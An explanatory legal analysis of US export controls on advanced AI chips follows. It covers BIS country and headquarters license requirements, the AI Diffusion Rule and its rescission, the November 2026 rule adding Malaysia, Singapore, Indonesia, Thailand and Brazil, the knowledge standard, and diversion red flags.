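When the license requirement covered only two destinations, a buyer in a third country could legally order chips without the exporter needing a license, then resell them to China. In October 2023 BIS therefore extended the requirement to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, more than 40 countries in total. D:4 includes the Gulf states, among them Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which were planning large AI data centers. D:1 includes Vietnam and several Central Asian states.

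In practice, the exemption for countries also in A:5 or A:6 applied only to Israel, which is in D:4, and Cyprus, which was in D:5. Both were also in A:6.

The license requirement for high-bandwidth memory covers fewer destinations, only Macau and the D:5 countries. A separate stack of memory could therefore go to Saudi Arabia without a license under this section, but a processor containing the same memory could not.

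### The AI Diffusion Rule's tiers and caps

BIS's January 2025 rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, replaced the 2023 list of countries with a worldwide license requirement for the most capable chips (3A090.a and corresponding entries). The list still applied to less capable chips in 3A090.b. Because every foreign sale of the most capable chips needed a license or an exception, BIS sorted countries by how easily a buyer could get one.

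The first tier had 18 close partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten members of the European Union. Companies headquartered in these countries could receive unlimited quantities of chips there. BIS would presumptively deny applications for Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5. Every other country was in a middle tier and had a cap on the quantity of chips it could receive.

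That cap was a TPP of 790 million for the three years from 2025 to 2027, or about 49,900 H100s per country. For comparison, the American company xAI had installed 100,000 H100s at a single site in Memphis by late 2024. Three provisions loosened the cap:

- An order of up to 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s, per buyer per year did not count toward it, under a license exception for small quantities.
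- A government that signed a security agreement with the United States could have its cap doubled.
- A company that passed a security review could get its own allowance in a given country, which rose to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027.

BIS wanted to stop diversion through third countries and to keep the largest AI training clusters in the United States and allied countries. The best argument for country caps was that they can achieve the second aim, while a list of suspect countries can't because it leaves huge clusters in friendly countries unrestricted.

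The rule's critics also had several good arguments. India and Malta had the same cap. Seventeen EU members, including Poland and Portugal, were in the middle tier, so a cloud company could expand freely in Germany but not in Poland, even though the EU is supposed to be a single market. Nvidia and others warned that capped countries would turn to Chinese suppliers. SIA (2025), the chip industry's trade association, went through individual provisions in its comments to BIS and argued that they were complex and impractical.

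Objections from allies seem to have mattered as much as those from companies. Morrison Foerster describes protests from both at the time of BIS's May 2025 announcement that it would not enforce the rule. BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

### The law since 19 November 2026

The AI Diffusion Rule had replaced the 2023 country list for the most capable chips, so BIS had to restore that list when it rescinded the worldwide license requirement. Morrison Foerster describes the November rule as restoring the earlier requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. BIS also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand to the same provision, § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A)(1).

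| Items | Destinations for which part 742 requires a license |
|---|---|
| Processors in 3A090.a and .b, computers in 4A090, matching ".z" items, and related software and technology | D:1, D:4 and D:5, except countries also in A:5 or A:6 |
| Advanced computing items, with related software and technology | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient qualifies as a US-headquartered company |
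| High-bandwidth memory in 3A090.c | Macau and D:5 |
| Specified chipmaking equipment, with related software and technology | Macau and D:5, under both § 742.4 and § 742.6 |

BIS's summary of the rule does not distinguish between 3A090.a and 3A090.b for the five new countries, so a seller should assume that both are covered. High-bandwidth memory probably isn't covered, because its country list is in paragraph (a)(6)(i) of § 742.6 and the five countries are in paragraph (a)(6)(iii).

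Singapore is an unusual addition because it is in Country Group A:6, the trusted group membership in which exempted Israel and Cyprus in 2023. BIS had to name Singapore individually for the requirement to apply. A Singaporean buyer can still qualify for a license exception reserved for trusted countries when it orders other sensitive goods, but an order for AI chips requires a license.

The Secretary of Commerce can designate further countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. The standard for designation is vague. BIS's summary of the rule describes the five countries as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", but the background section calls the risk "unacceptable", which sounds harder to meet. A company planning a data center in India or the Philippines has little basis for judging whether that country could be designated.

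BIS also intends to watch for countries that tolerate evasion. The consequences it lists for these countries include import restrictions, new license requirements for chips, and a lower status in the export control system. The consequences for foreign companies involved in evasion include placement on the Entity List and temporary export bans.

According to Morrison Foerster, the rule has a conditional 30-day savings clause for shipments that were en route when it took effect. Counted from 19 November, the 30 days end on 19 December 2026. BIS's savings clauses usually require that the goods were aboard a carrier, under an actual order, on the effective date, so a signed contract for servers still in a warehouse would normally not be enough.

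Some early news coverage suggested a longer grace period. Garekar (2026) wrote in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the rule would take effect 90 days after publication, and Johnson (2026) wrote in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that companies with pending sales had 90 days to get a license. Both seem to have misread a provision of the remote access control (§ 744.24) that gives 90 days to data centers that were already serving Chinese companies. An exporter who relied on either article to ship servers to a Malaysian company in December without a license would violate the rule.

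### The exclusion for American companies

A seller needs no license under part 742 to supply servers for Microsoft's own data center in Johor, Malaysia, because the requirement excludes companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent. The seller would need a license to supply the same servers to a Malaysian company building a data center next door.

The exclusion applies only to the five countries. Microsoft would not benefit from it in Abu Dhabi, because the United Arab Emirates is on the list through D:4. The exclusion also depends on the recipient. If Microsoft later sells its used servers in Johor to a Malaysian company, the sale is an in-country transfer to a buyer that doesn't qualify.

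The exclusion is harder to apply when cloud companies rent from each other, as they often do. Suppose a Singaporean operator buys the servers for a site in Johor and leases all of them to Microsoft. Morrison Foerster describes the exclusion as covering US-headquartered "ultimate consignees or end users". The Singaporean operator is the consignee because it receives the servers. Microsoft is the end user in an everyday sense, but BIS has long held that renting out computing power does not transfer the chips, and on that view the operator may be both consignee and end user. A seller in this position would be wise to ask BIS for an advisory opinion before shipping.

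As BIS's summary is worded, a company qualifies if either it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. A firm headquartered in California would therefore qualify even if a Malaysian or Chinese group owned it, but part 744 would still require a license for the Chinese-owned firm because of its parent.

Whoever exports, reexports or transfers chips under the exclusion must report the shipments. An American cloud company doesn't have to report servers it only receives, but it does have to report servers it ships from its own warehouse in Texas to its own site in Thailand. BIS made reporting a condition of the exclusion, which applies "provided certain reporting requirements are met". A seller that fails to report may therefore have made an unlicensed export, which is more serious than filing a report late. The reports also give BIS a record of chips going to American companies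 in these countries, which it would otherwise lack because no license is required.

### Why these five countries?

BIS's stated reason is diversion, and the public evidence of diversion is strongest for Malaysia and Singapore. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly deceiving server suppliers about the servers' destination. That November, US prosecutors brought a case over Nvidia chips allegedly sent to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Authorities in Singapore and the United States are also investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centers across Southeast Asia. Johnson cites reports that some of these chips may have gone to China.

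Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, strengthened the case, perhaps unintentionally, when he told parliament that his officials were struggling to enforce the US rules because they had no proper records of who in Malaysia buys the chips. He asked Washington for the names, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Since July 2025 Malaysia has required notice before anyone exports or transships American AI chips, but the rule depends on smugglers reporting themselves. The country also has many sites to watch, with 117 approved data center projects according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

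The US government may not have a full list to share. Many AI servers go straight from factories in Taiwan to Southeast Asia, so the sellers file no US customs declaration. A license requirement would provide the missing information, because sellers would have to tell BIS who the buyer is before shipping.

The public case for listing Indonesia and Brazil is much weaker. In the best-known Indonesian example, a Chinese start-up rented Nvidia chips in Jakarta, and the chips never left the data center. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticizes BIS for never explaining why Brazil is on a list with four Southeast Asian hubs. It suggests that the most likely reason is a data center under construction in the port of Pécem for TikTok, whose parent company, ByteDance, is Chinese.

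If that is right, "diversion" does not describe the concern well, but the listing would still have a practical effect. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as the one that selects TikTok videos, from the remote access control. If a Brazilian company owned the chips and TikTok used them only for recommendations, § 744.24 might not require a license. The country requirement would still apply, so BIS could review the project before any chips arrived.

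A country-based license requirement lets BIS check buyers itself, using intelligence that a server maker doesn't have. One objection is that the country list is redundant, because Part 744 already covers buyers with a Chinese parent and data centers that serve Chinese companies, so the list mostly adds honest local businesses. But both Part 744 controls depend on the seller finding out who is behind the buyer or its customers, and a well-made shell company in Kuala Lumpur looks like an honest local business. That seems a good reason for the country requirement in places where shell companies are known to operate, but a weak one elsewhere.

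A broker who can no longer smuggle chips through Malaysia can also move to a country that isn't on the list, as brokers presumably did after 2023. BIS can respond by designating more countries, but at least some of the chips will always have gone by then.

### How the governments and companies have responded

Companies in the five countries object most to the unequal treatment. Garekar describes a two-tier market in Singapore, where local and other non-US operators need licenses but Amazon, Microsoft and Google are exempt. Customers in a hurry will tend to choose a cloud company that already has its chips, which favors the exempt companies. BIS has a security argument for the difference, because it can inspect and punish American companies more easily. But Japanese and German companies with no link to China also need a license in Malaysia, and their unequal treatment is harder to justify.

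Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on non-US investors, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). This concedes very little on the country requirement, since BIS excluded American firms from it. Malaysia also cannot exempt other firms, because BIS's jurisdiction applies to the chips wherever they go. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, and CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports analysts' warnings that closer scrutiny could slow the sector's growth.

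Singapore has been more accommodating. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore could help the United States check how companies in Singapore use AI chips (Tham, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, 2026). The two governments have since agreed to follow up on arrangements for "trusted access" (CNA, *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*, 2026). But Singapore's home affairs ministry has said that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help its investigations despite repeated requests, especially over the American server maker Super Micro. If so, US agencies are responsible for some of the enforcement gap that BIS attributes to Singapore.

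Brazil's government is still assessing the effects of the rule. *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio* (Queiroz, 2026) notes that the rule is a license requirement, not an embargo, but could affect the federal government's planned purchase of a supercomputer. The supplier now needs a US license, even though a Brazilian government agency is unlikely to be a front for a Chinese AI company.

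## License requirements by where a company is headquartered

Since November 2023, BIS has required a license to export advanced chips to a buyer if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, even when the destination itself does not trigger a license requirement. For example, a cloud company in Beijing might order 1,000 H100s for its subsidiary in Frankfurt. Part 742's country rules do not require a license for Germany, but the headquarters rule does require one for this order because the parent, which decides how the chips are used, is in Beijing. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* lists this requirement among the 2023 measures against circumvention.

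### What the test covers

The original headquarters requirement, in § 744.23(a)(3)(i), gave the example of "a PRC-headquartered cloud or data server provider". It applied only where part 742 did not already require a license for everyone. Together, the two requirements covered Chinese companies in every foreign country. For example, BIS exempted Israel from the part 742 requirement, so an Israeli company in Tel Aviv could buy H100s without a license, but a Chinese company's laboratory there could not.

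A buyer meets the test if either it or its parent is headquartered in a covered country. If a German carmaker's Shanghai subsidiary, which is headquartered in China, orders AI servers for a branch in Tokyo, the seller needs a license even though the group is German. A Chinese company's Frankfurt subsidiary meets the test through its parent, even though its own head office is in Germany.

The chips also have to be "for" such a company, but they don't have to be delivered to it. If the Beijing company buys servers and has them installed in a building that a German firm owns and runs, the servers are still for the Beijing company.

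The license requirement based on where a company is headquartered does not cover sales inside the United States, because they are not exports. For example, a Chinese company's subsidiary in California can buy H100s from a Texas dealer without a license. The requirement can apply if someone later sends the chips abroad.

### From part 744 to part 742

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2023) created the requirement, effective 17 November 2023. It covered both the most capable chips (the ".a" items) and the less capable ones (the ".b" items). Because the requirement was in part 744, it applied only to a seller with "knowledge" that the item was going to a company that met the test, so a seller with no reason to suspect a Chinese parent did not violate it.

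In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement for ".a" items to § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A) and left the ".b" items in § 744.23. The new paragraph, which eCFR's *Regional stability* still showed in June 2026, required a license to send ".a" items "to or within any destination worldwide". It did not mention headquarters, but it still covered the Frankfurt subsidiary because it covered every foreign buyer. It also dropped the knowledge condition, so a seller who shipped without a license now violated the paragraph even if the buyer had hidden its Chinese parent.

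The remote access rule ended the worldwide requirement in November 2026. In the opening of the preamble, BIS described the headquarters requirement as in force "at present" but cited no section for it. BIS called the new control on data centers, which applies the same test to cloud customers, a "logical extension" of that requirement. Reversing the AI Diffusion Rule's amendments would return the ".a" items to § 744.23(a)(3), where they would be subject to the same knowledge condition as the ".b" items. An exporter to the Frankfurt subsidiary needs a license regardless of which section contains the requirement, but the section determines whether an honest mistake about the buyer's parent is a violation.

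### The May 2025 announcement

The confusion dates from when the requirement was in part 742. Most of the AI Diffusion Rule had a compliance date of 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, BIS said in a press release that it had told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. By then, the rule's worldwide requirement was the only provision in the code requiring a license to send an H100 to a Chinese subsidiary in Germany. A company could read the press release as suspending either the whole paragraph containing that requirement or only what the rule had added.

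The press release was not carefully drafted even on its main subject, the rescission of the rule. The web page, dated 13 May, said the Commerce Department had "announced" the rescission, while the PDF, dated 12 May, said the department had "initiated" it. Commerce later explained that it had only begun the process.

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) whether the announcement was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. Under that law, an agency must send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, before the rule takes effect. Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to overturn it. In its decision of 12 May 2026, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO concluded that the announcement was a rule. Warren had the decision printed in the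 Congressional Record (2026) on 18 May.

Commerce had argued that the announcement was only the start of a rulemaking, so there was no final action for Congress to review. GAO accepted that argument for the planned rescission but not for the order to stop enforcing. Commerce had not asked for comments on that order or described any further step that might change it, so GAO treated it as a final decision.

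Commerce also argued that it had merely used its enforcement discretion. It cited two earlier GAO decisions, on a Justice Department policy of prosecuting all illegal entry and on the end of a program that returned migrants to Mexico. GAO replied that those policies had not changed people's legal rights, whereas this one in practice suspended duties to obtain licenses and file reports. GAO found a closer match in a January 2026 decision on credit unions, whose regulator had used a press statement to drop a duty to report overdraft income. Commerce had weakened its case by telling GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which is hard to reconcile with a purely internal instruction to staff.

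According to the law firm Pillsbury, the decision meant that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and that nothing had validly excused companies from complying. On that view, a company that sold H100s to a German manufacturer in 2025 without a license or a license exception had broken the law, even though BIS had publicly said it would not enforce the rule. The decision weakened the idea that BIS had already ended the rule, but the practical danger to companies was small, because GAO's opinions do not bind BIS or the courts and a company prosecuted by a later administration could cite the press release in its defense.

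### The guidance of 31 May 2026

BIS responded to companies' questions less than three weeks later, on a Sunday. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) call this "a rare weekend release" in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*.

BIS confirmed that it still enforced the headquarters requirement for ".a" items. It said its non-enforcement policy covered sales under § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A) only if neither the buyer nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, because the headquarters requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule. If either was headquartered there, the seller had to apply for a license unless one of a few exceptions was available.

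Under General Prohibition Ten, if a data center operator read this answer and realized that its servers containing such chips had arrived without a necessary license, it could no longer lawfully run or scrap them.

BIS therefore added that, "until further notice", the guidance does not require "bona fide operators of data centers" whose activities otherwise comply with the EAR to stop the "ongoing use, storage, disposal, or servicing" of the items. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* reads this allowance as covering data centers that may have received chips without a valid license. Baker McKenzie interprets it in its Japanese alert as limited relief from General Prohibition Ten.

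The allowance is narrower than it may look:

- It does not excuse whoever shipped the chips. BIS directed readers to its procedure for voluntary self-disclosure, in which a company reports its own violation.
- It names servicing but not financing. A technician can repair the servers, while a bank that knows their history and lends against them has no clear protection.
- It concerns chips already in place. An operator that orders more for a Chinese-headquartered company needs a license for them.
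- BIS can withdraw it at any time.

BIS did not define "bona fide operators". Baker McKenzie thinks the term could cover several kinds of data center business, which matters because one company often owns the building, another owns the servers, and a third runs them. It advises operators to reassess their obligations whenever they add customers, expand capacity or change their services. It is also unclear whether the Chinese-headquartered company that received the chips can be a bona fide operator. The wording does not exclude it, and BIS may have wanted to avoid a sudden shutdown of data centers with many innocent customers. But a company that knew it needed a license and hid its parent from the seller would struggle to show that it is bona fide.

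### Did the older requirement survive?

BIS's reasoning in the guidance is short. Set out in full, it seems to be this:

1. From 17 November 2023, the EAR required a license to send these chips to a Chinese-headquartered company in any foreign country.
2. The AI Diffusion Rule moved that requirement into a broader one and did not abolish it.
3. In May 2025 BIS stopped enforcing only what the AI Diffusion Rule had added.
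4. The requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies therefore remained both law and enforceable.

The license requirement clearly remained in law. A sale to the Frankfurt subsidiary needed a license under § 744.23 in December 2024 and under § 742.6 in June 2025, and a press release could not change the regulations. But the same argument applies to a sale to a wholly German company, which also required a license under the same paragraph in June 2025. To explain why it would punish the first sale and ignore the second, BIS has to rely on its claim that the announcement suspended only the additions.

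GAO's decision can be used to argue either side of that question. In May 2026, GAO described the announcement as a "blanket non-enforcement policy" and cited § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A) among the requirements the announcement had suspended. An exporter could read it the same way. But GAO also wrote that the order to staff "effectively sets aside the AI Diffusion Rule's revisions". Without those revisions, § 744.23 goes back to its 2023 wording, which contains the headquarters requirement for all these chips.

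The less capable chips give BIS a better argument. The AI Diffusion Rule never moved the headquarters requirement for these chips out of § 744.23, so the May 2025 announcement did not affect it. If the announcement had suspended the requirement for ".a" items, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Frankfurt would have needed a license to buy a weaker data center chip but could have bought H100s without one. It is hard to believe that BIS intended this, or that a careful exporter would have thought it did.

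The objection about fair notice is strongest for sales between 13 May 2025 and 31 May 2026. US courts are reluctant to let an agency punish a company that had no fair warning that its conduct was illegal. The code gave that warning, so the company would have to argue that BIS had misled it about the code. There is some precedent for this argument in *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corporation* (1973), where the Supreme Court held that a company should have been allowed to present evidence that an agency's published regulations had misled it about what a statute prohibited.

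There was real confusion, which Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) attributes to the May 2025 announcement. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes the requirement as "fully in force" despite that announcement, but the firm wrote this after BIS had answered, so it is weak evidence of what was clear before. A company that got a reasoned opinion from its lawyers in 2025 and kept it on file would have a respectable defense, while one that knew its customer was Chinese and assumed BIS had lost interest would have a poor one.

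Another objection is that BIS used guidance to set terms that belonged in a regulation. For ".a" items, whether BIS would punish a sale depended on where the buyer was headquartered, which the operative paragraph did not mention. An exporter had to start with a requirement that covered everyone, take out what the press release excluded and add back what the guidance restored. BIS can answer that the duty came from the code and that the guidance only explained its enforcement policy. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts BIS from the usual requirement to propose a rule and take comments, so its failure to consult is not in itself a legal defect.

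That answer is less convincing on whether the seller had to know about the buyer's headquarters or parent. The requirement that predated the AI Diffusion Rule applied only to sellers who did, but the paragraph BIS said it was enforcing had no such limit. If the requirement survived because it predated the rule, its earlier conditions should have survived too, and a seller deceived by a shell company should not have been liable. The guidance did not address this.

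Under GAO's reasoning, the guidance might also be a rule that had to go to Congress, since it too is a general statement about enforcement that BIS published without a rulemaking. But GAO's decision cites a court case in which a letter was not a rule because it only restated an agency's established interpretation. Whether the guidance had to go to Congress may therefore depend on whether BIS's position was already established in May 2026, which is the question companies had been asking.

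A formal stay would have avoided most of this by restoring the 2023 text of § 744.23, including the headquarters requirement. BIS (2025) published such a stay for a different rule in November 2025.

### Companies that are hard to place

As of May 2024, section 744.23 did not define "headquartered" or "ultimate parent company". For most buyers, the headquarters and ultimate parent company are obvious. The following cases are harder, and the conclusions about them are inferences from the section's wording.

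Suppose a Beijing start-up moves its head office to Singapore, as the AI company Manus did in 2025. If it still has a parent company in Beijing, the move does not change the license requirements. If the top company itself has moved, the test is where its headquarters is now, and the founders' nationality does not matter. It should not matter that most of the engineers are still in Beijing, provided that the executives run the company from Singapore. A nominal office there would not be enough if the executives still made the decisions in Beijing.

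Since November 2026 the start-up has needed a license for chips delivered in Singapore, wherever it is headquartered, because of the country requirement. That requirement does not apply in Japan, so if the company builds a data center there, a genuine change of headquarters would remove the need for a license unless another part of the EAR applied. Chinese founders therefore have a strong incentive to move their headquarters, and BIS has a reason to examine such moves closely.

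A Chinese company and a Japanese company might set up a joint venture to run a data center business in Osaka. If the Chinese partner owns 70 percent and appoints the management, it is the parent, and the headquarters test applies. If it owns 30 percent and the Japanese partner controls the business, the ultimate parent is Japanese. If each owns 50 percent, there may be no single parent, and the wording does not cover that case.

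In the section's license review policy, BIS asked whether a buyer was "majority-owned" by a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. In the license requirement it wrote "ultimate parent company" instead, so the two phrases presumably mean different things. They can give different results, for example, if the Chinese subsidiary of an American company owns 60 percent of the Osaka venture. The venture's majority owner is then headquartered in China, but its ultimate parent is American.

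This suggests that control matters more than an exact percentage. In a venture split equally, a Chinese partner that chooses the chief executive and has the casting vote looks much more like a parent than one with no say in management. The ownership rule for listed entities, which BIS (2025) issued that September and suspended in November, sets a 50 percent threshold and adds together the shares of several listed owners. The headquarters test does neither, so if three unrelated Chinese companies each owned 30 percent of the Osaka venture, it would be 90 percent Chinese-owned but have no Chinese parent unless they acted together.

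Many large Chinese technology groups have a top company registered in the Cayman Islands. Alibaba is one, but its headquarters is in Hangzhou. The test depends on where a company is headquartered, not where it is registered, so Alibaba's subsidiaries meet it wherever they are.

The headquarters of a small private group is harder to identify. Its top company may be a Cayman entity with no staff and no office beyond its registration agent's address, while its owner runs everything from Shenzhen. If "headquartered" meant the registered address, anyone could get around the test with inexpensive paperwork. The sensible reading is that the holding company is headquartered in Shenzhen, where its owner directs it.

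The headquarters test may not cover a Chinese-owned company that has no parent company. If a Chinese citizen living in Singapore personally owns a Singaporean data center firm, the owner is not a "parent company", and the firm's own headquarters is in Singapore. An investment fund raises the same problem if most of its money comes from China but its managers work in Tokyo. The remote access rule requires chip exporters, foundries and data centers to look for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in Macau or a D:5 country, so an exporter may well discover the Chinese owner or investors. The exporter should then ask more about who runs the business, but Chinese money alone does not satisfy the headquarters test.

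## What an exporter must know and check

The EAR's definition of "knowledge" largely determines how thoroughly a seller must check a buyer for a Chinese parent company or any other problem. The definition is broader than the everyday meaning, so a seller can have "knowledge" of a fact that nobody confirmed to it.

### The definition of knowledge

Section 772.1 defines knowledge of a circumstance and treats "know", "reason to know" and "reason to believe" as variants of the term. The definition, quoted on NYU's blog on compliance and enforcement, covers both "positive knowledge that the circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur" and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". That awareness can be inferred from "conscious disregard of facts known to a person" or "willful avoidance of facts".

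Suppose a company in Osaka orders 100 AI servers. Japan is not on the country list, so the seller's main concern is whether the buyer has a Chinese parent company.

- The seller has *actual knowledge* if the buyer's director writes that the servers are for the parent company in Shenzhen.
- It is *aware of a high probability* if nobody says so, but the buyer's bills go to Shenzhen and the sales team concludes that it is probably a subsidiary.
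- It *deliberately avoids the facts* if a manager tells the sales team not to ask who owns the buyer, in case the answer stops the sale.

Under the definition, avoiding the facts is evidence of awareness and not a separate kind of knowledge. BIS can argue that the manager forbade the question because they already suspected the answer.

The EAR give no percentage for a "high probability". In 2004 BIS proposed replacing the phrase with "more likely than not" and adding a "reasonable person" standard, which would have made it easier to hold a careless seller responsible for what it should have noticed. BIS never adopted the proposal, so an exporter can argue that carelessness alone is not knowledge, though BIS can point to the words "reason to know" in response.

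The "high probability" wording has been in the EAR since 1996, but BIS has recently relied on it more. *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (Carlson, 2025) cites a $140 million resolution with a maker of chip-design software in July 2025. BIS based its part of the resolution on what the company had reason to know, as well as what it actually knew.

### Which requirements depend on knowledge

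| Provision | Does the exporter's knowledge matter? |
|---|---|
| Country requirements in part 742 | No. An honest mistake is still a violation. |
| Weapons and military-intelligence end uses in part 744 | Yes, unless BIS has notified the exporter |
| Headquarters requirement in § 744.23 | Yes |
| General Prohibition Ten | Yes. The person must know of a past, imminent or intended violation. |
| Criminal penalties | Prosecutors must prove that the violation was willful. |

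A seller who ships Nvidia L4 cards to Vietnam, mistakenly believing that the gaming note excludes them from 3A090, has violated part 742. BIS can impose a civil penalty without proving knowledge. BIS considers the mistake when setting the size of the penalty, and the mistake should normally protect the seller from prosecution.

BIS says the weapons-related controls and General Prohibition Ten depend on knowledge. A seller can less easily claim not to have known that a party was on the Entity List, because BIS publishes the names and checking them takes minutes.

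### The red flags for advanced chips

BIS has long told exporters to look for "red flags", meaning unusual circumstances that suggest an improper destination, user or use. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added 11 for chips and servers:

- **Purchase history:** the customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, or it did but its orders have risen significantly since.
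- **Addresses:** the delivery or installation address is unknown. The customer orders more chips than an individual could use but gives only a home address. Its office is a virtual office, law office or shipping company, or it shares an address with a party on a US restricted list.
- **Business:** the company has almost no presence online, or its English website differs suspiciously from the version in another language. The named recipient is in a business, such as freight forwarding, that would not normally need many AI chips.
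- **Ownership and country:** the seller cannot establish where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, or the purchaser's address is in a country for which the chips need a license.
- **Data centers:** the site cannot confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space for the servers, or a cloud provider cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

Many honest customers will raise at least one of these flags. Every AI company founded after October 2022 lacks an earlier purchase history, and an older company that has expanded its data centers will show a significant increase in purchases. BIS's list is therefore more useful for deciding which customers to question than which to refuse. If a two-year-old company has a known parent, a finished data center and a plausible business, its age is a simple explanation for its lack of history.

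The flag for the purchaser's country refers to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, so its wording does not cover Malaysia or Singapore, where advanced chips have needed a license only since November 2026. A seller should not infer that BIS has no concerns about those countries.

Some of the flags also apply to domestic customers. A seller who knows that an American buyer will ship the chips abroad without a license risks violating General Prohibition Ten or aiding the buyer's violation.

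### Checks on customers and data centers

BIS recommends the closest checks for new customers and for companies that rent out computing power, especially outside Country Group A:1. The seller should find out when the customer was incorporated, who owns it and whether the order fits its business. The seller should also tell the customer that the chips are subject to the EAR and which destinations require a license.

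Next, the seller should get a signed statement about everyone in the transaction. BIS suggests that the statement include the addresses where the servers will be delivered and installed, the headquarters of the customer and the end user, and the items' classifications. It should also specify whether the customer will use the servers, keep them in stock, resell them or rent out access to them. A new customer should provide its business license.

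A cloud provider should also attest that it does not give companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country access to advanced chips for training AI models. BIS warned in its policy statement of the same date that such training could trigger the weapons and military-intelligence controls.

For the data center, BIS recommends a written statement that the end user is allowed to operate there and that the building can run the servers. BIS treats a visit by the supplier as best practice, with an independent certified auditor as the alternative. A visit provides better evidence than another form because a dishonest customer can sign a form more easily than produce a building with the right power supply.

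BIS advises extra scrutiny of sites able to run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips. Nvidia's standard eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts, so 10 megawatts can run roughly 7,800 H100s, not counting cooling. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), the November 2026 control on remote access caps covered use at a total TPP of 12 million unless BIS approves more. That is about 758 H100s, or one megawatt of servers, so a site far below BIS's 2025 threshold can still need close attention.

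### What happens when a seller ignores a red flag

These checks are recommendations, and a seller does not violate the EAR merely by skipping one. Under BIS's general "know your customer" guidance, a seller can usually rely on what the customer says unless there is a red flag, which creates a duty to inquire.

If the inquiry produces a satisfactory explanation, the seller can proceed and should keep a record of the explanation. If it does not, the seller should hold the shipment and either apply for a license or submit the facts to BIS. Proceeding without a satisfactory explanation gives BIS evidence of conscious disregard, from which it can infer knowledge.

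A company can't avoid liability by keeping its sales staff uninformed. BIS calls that "self-blinding" and treats it as an aggravating factor. BIS can also attribute an employee's knowledge to the company, so a warning emailed to one engineer may count against the company even if its compliance department never saw it.

What a seller learns after delivery counts too, since General Prohibition Ten bars it from servicing goods that it knows someone exported unlawfully.

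### General Prohibition Ten and Huawei's chips

In May 2025 BIS applied General Prohibition Ten to chips that meet the 3A090 thresholds and were developed or produced by companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) names Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D processors.

BIS reasoned in steps:

1. A Chinese designer of such a chip probably used US design software, or its factory probably used equipment based on US technology. Either can make the chip subject to the EAR.
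2. Sending the design files to the factory therefore probably needed a license, as did delivering the finished chips to the designer or seller.
3. Some of the companies involved may also be on the Entity List, as Huawei is, which can create a further license requirement.
4. Unless BIS issued the necessary licenses, making the chip probably violated the EAR. Anyone who then buys, uses, finances or services it risks a violation too.

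The last step depends on the company's knowledge, and the guidance does much to establish it. A company that has read BIS's warning of a "high probability" that such a chip needed a license can hardly claim it was unaware of that possibility. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* describes BIS as conferring its own knowledge on industry. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability-Based Enforcement* treats the guidance as part of a wider shift toward enforcement on this basis.

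BIS's general statement about Huawei's Ascend chips does not by itself prove a violation involving a particular chip, since BIS cannot create a violation by announcing that one is likely. But BIS decides the license applications, so its warning is better evidence than a rumor or a newspaper report. BIS also tells buyers to ask the supplier for proof that both the design files and the finished chips were authorized, and a buyer that gets no answer is in a weak position.

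BIS made one exception, for a party that obtains a chip solely to test or evaluate its technical capabilities. A laboratory can take apart an Ascend 910C to measure it, but the exception does not cover running the laboratory's own models on a rack of them.

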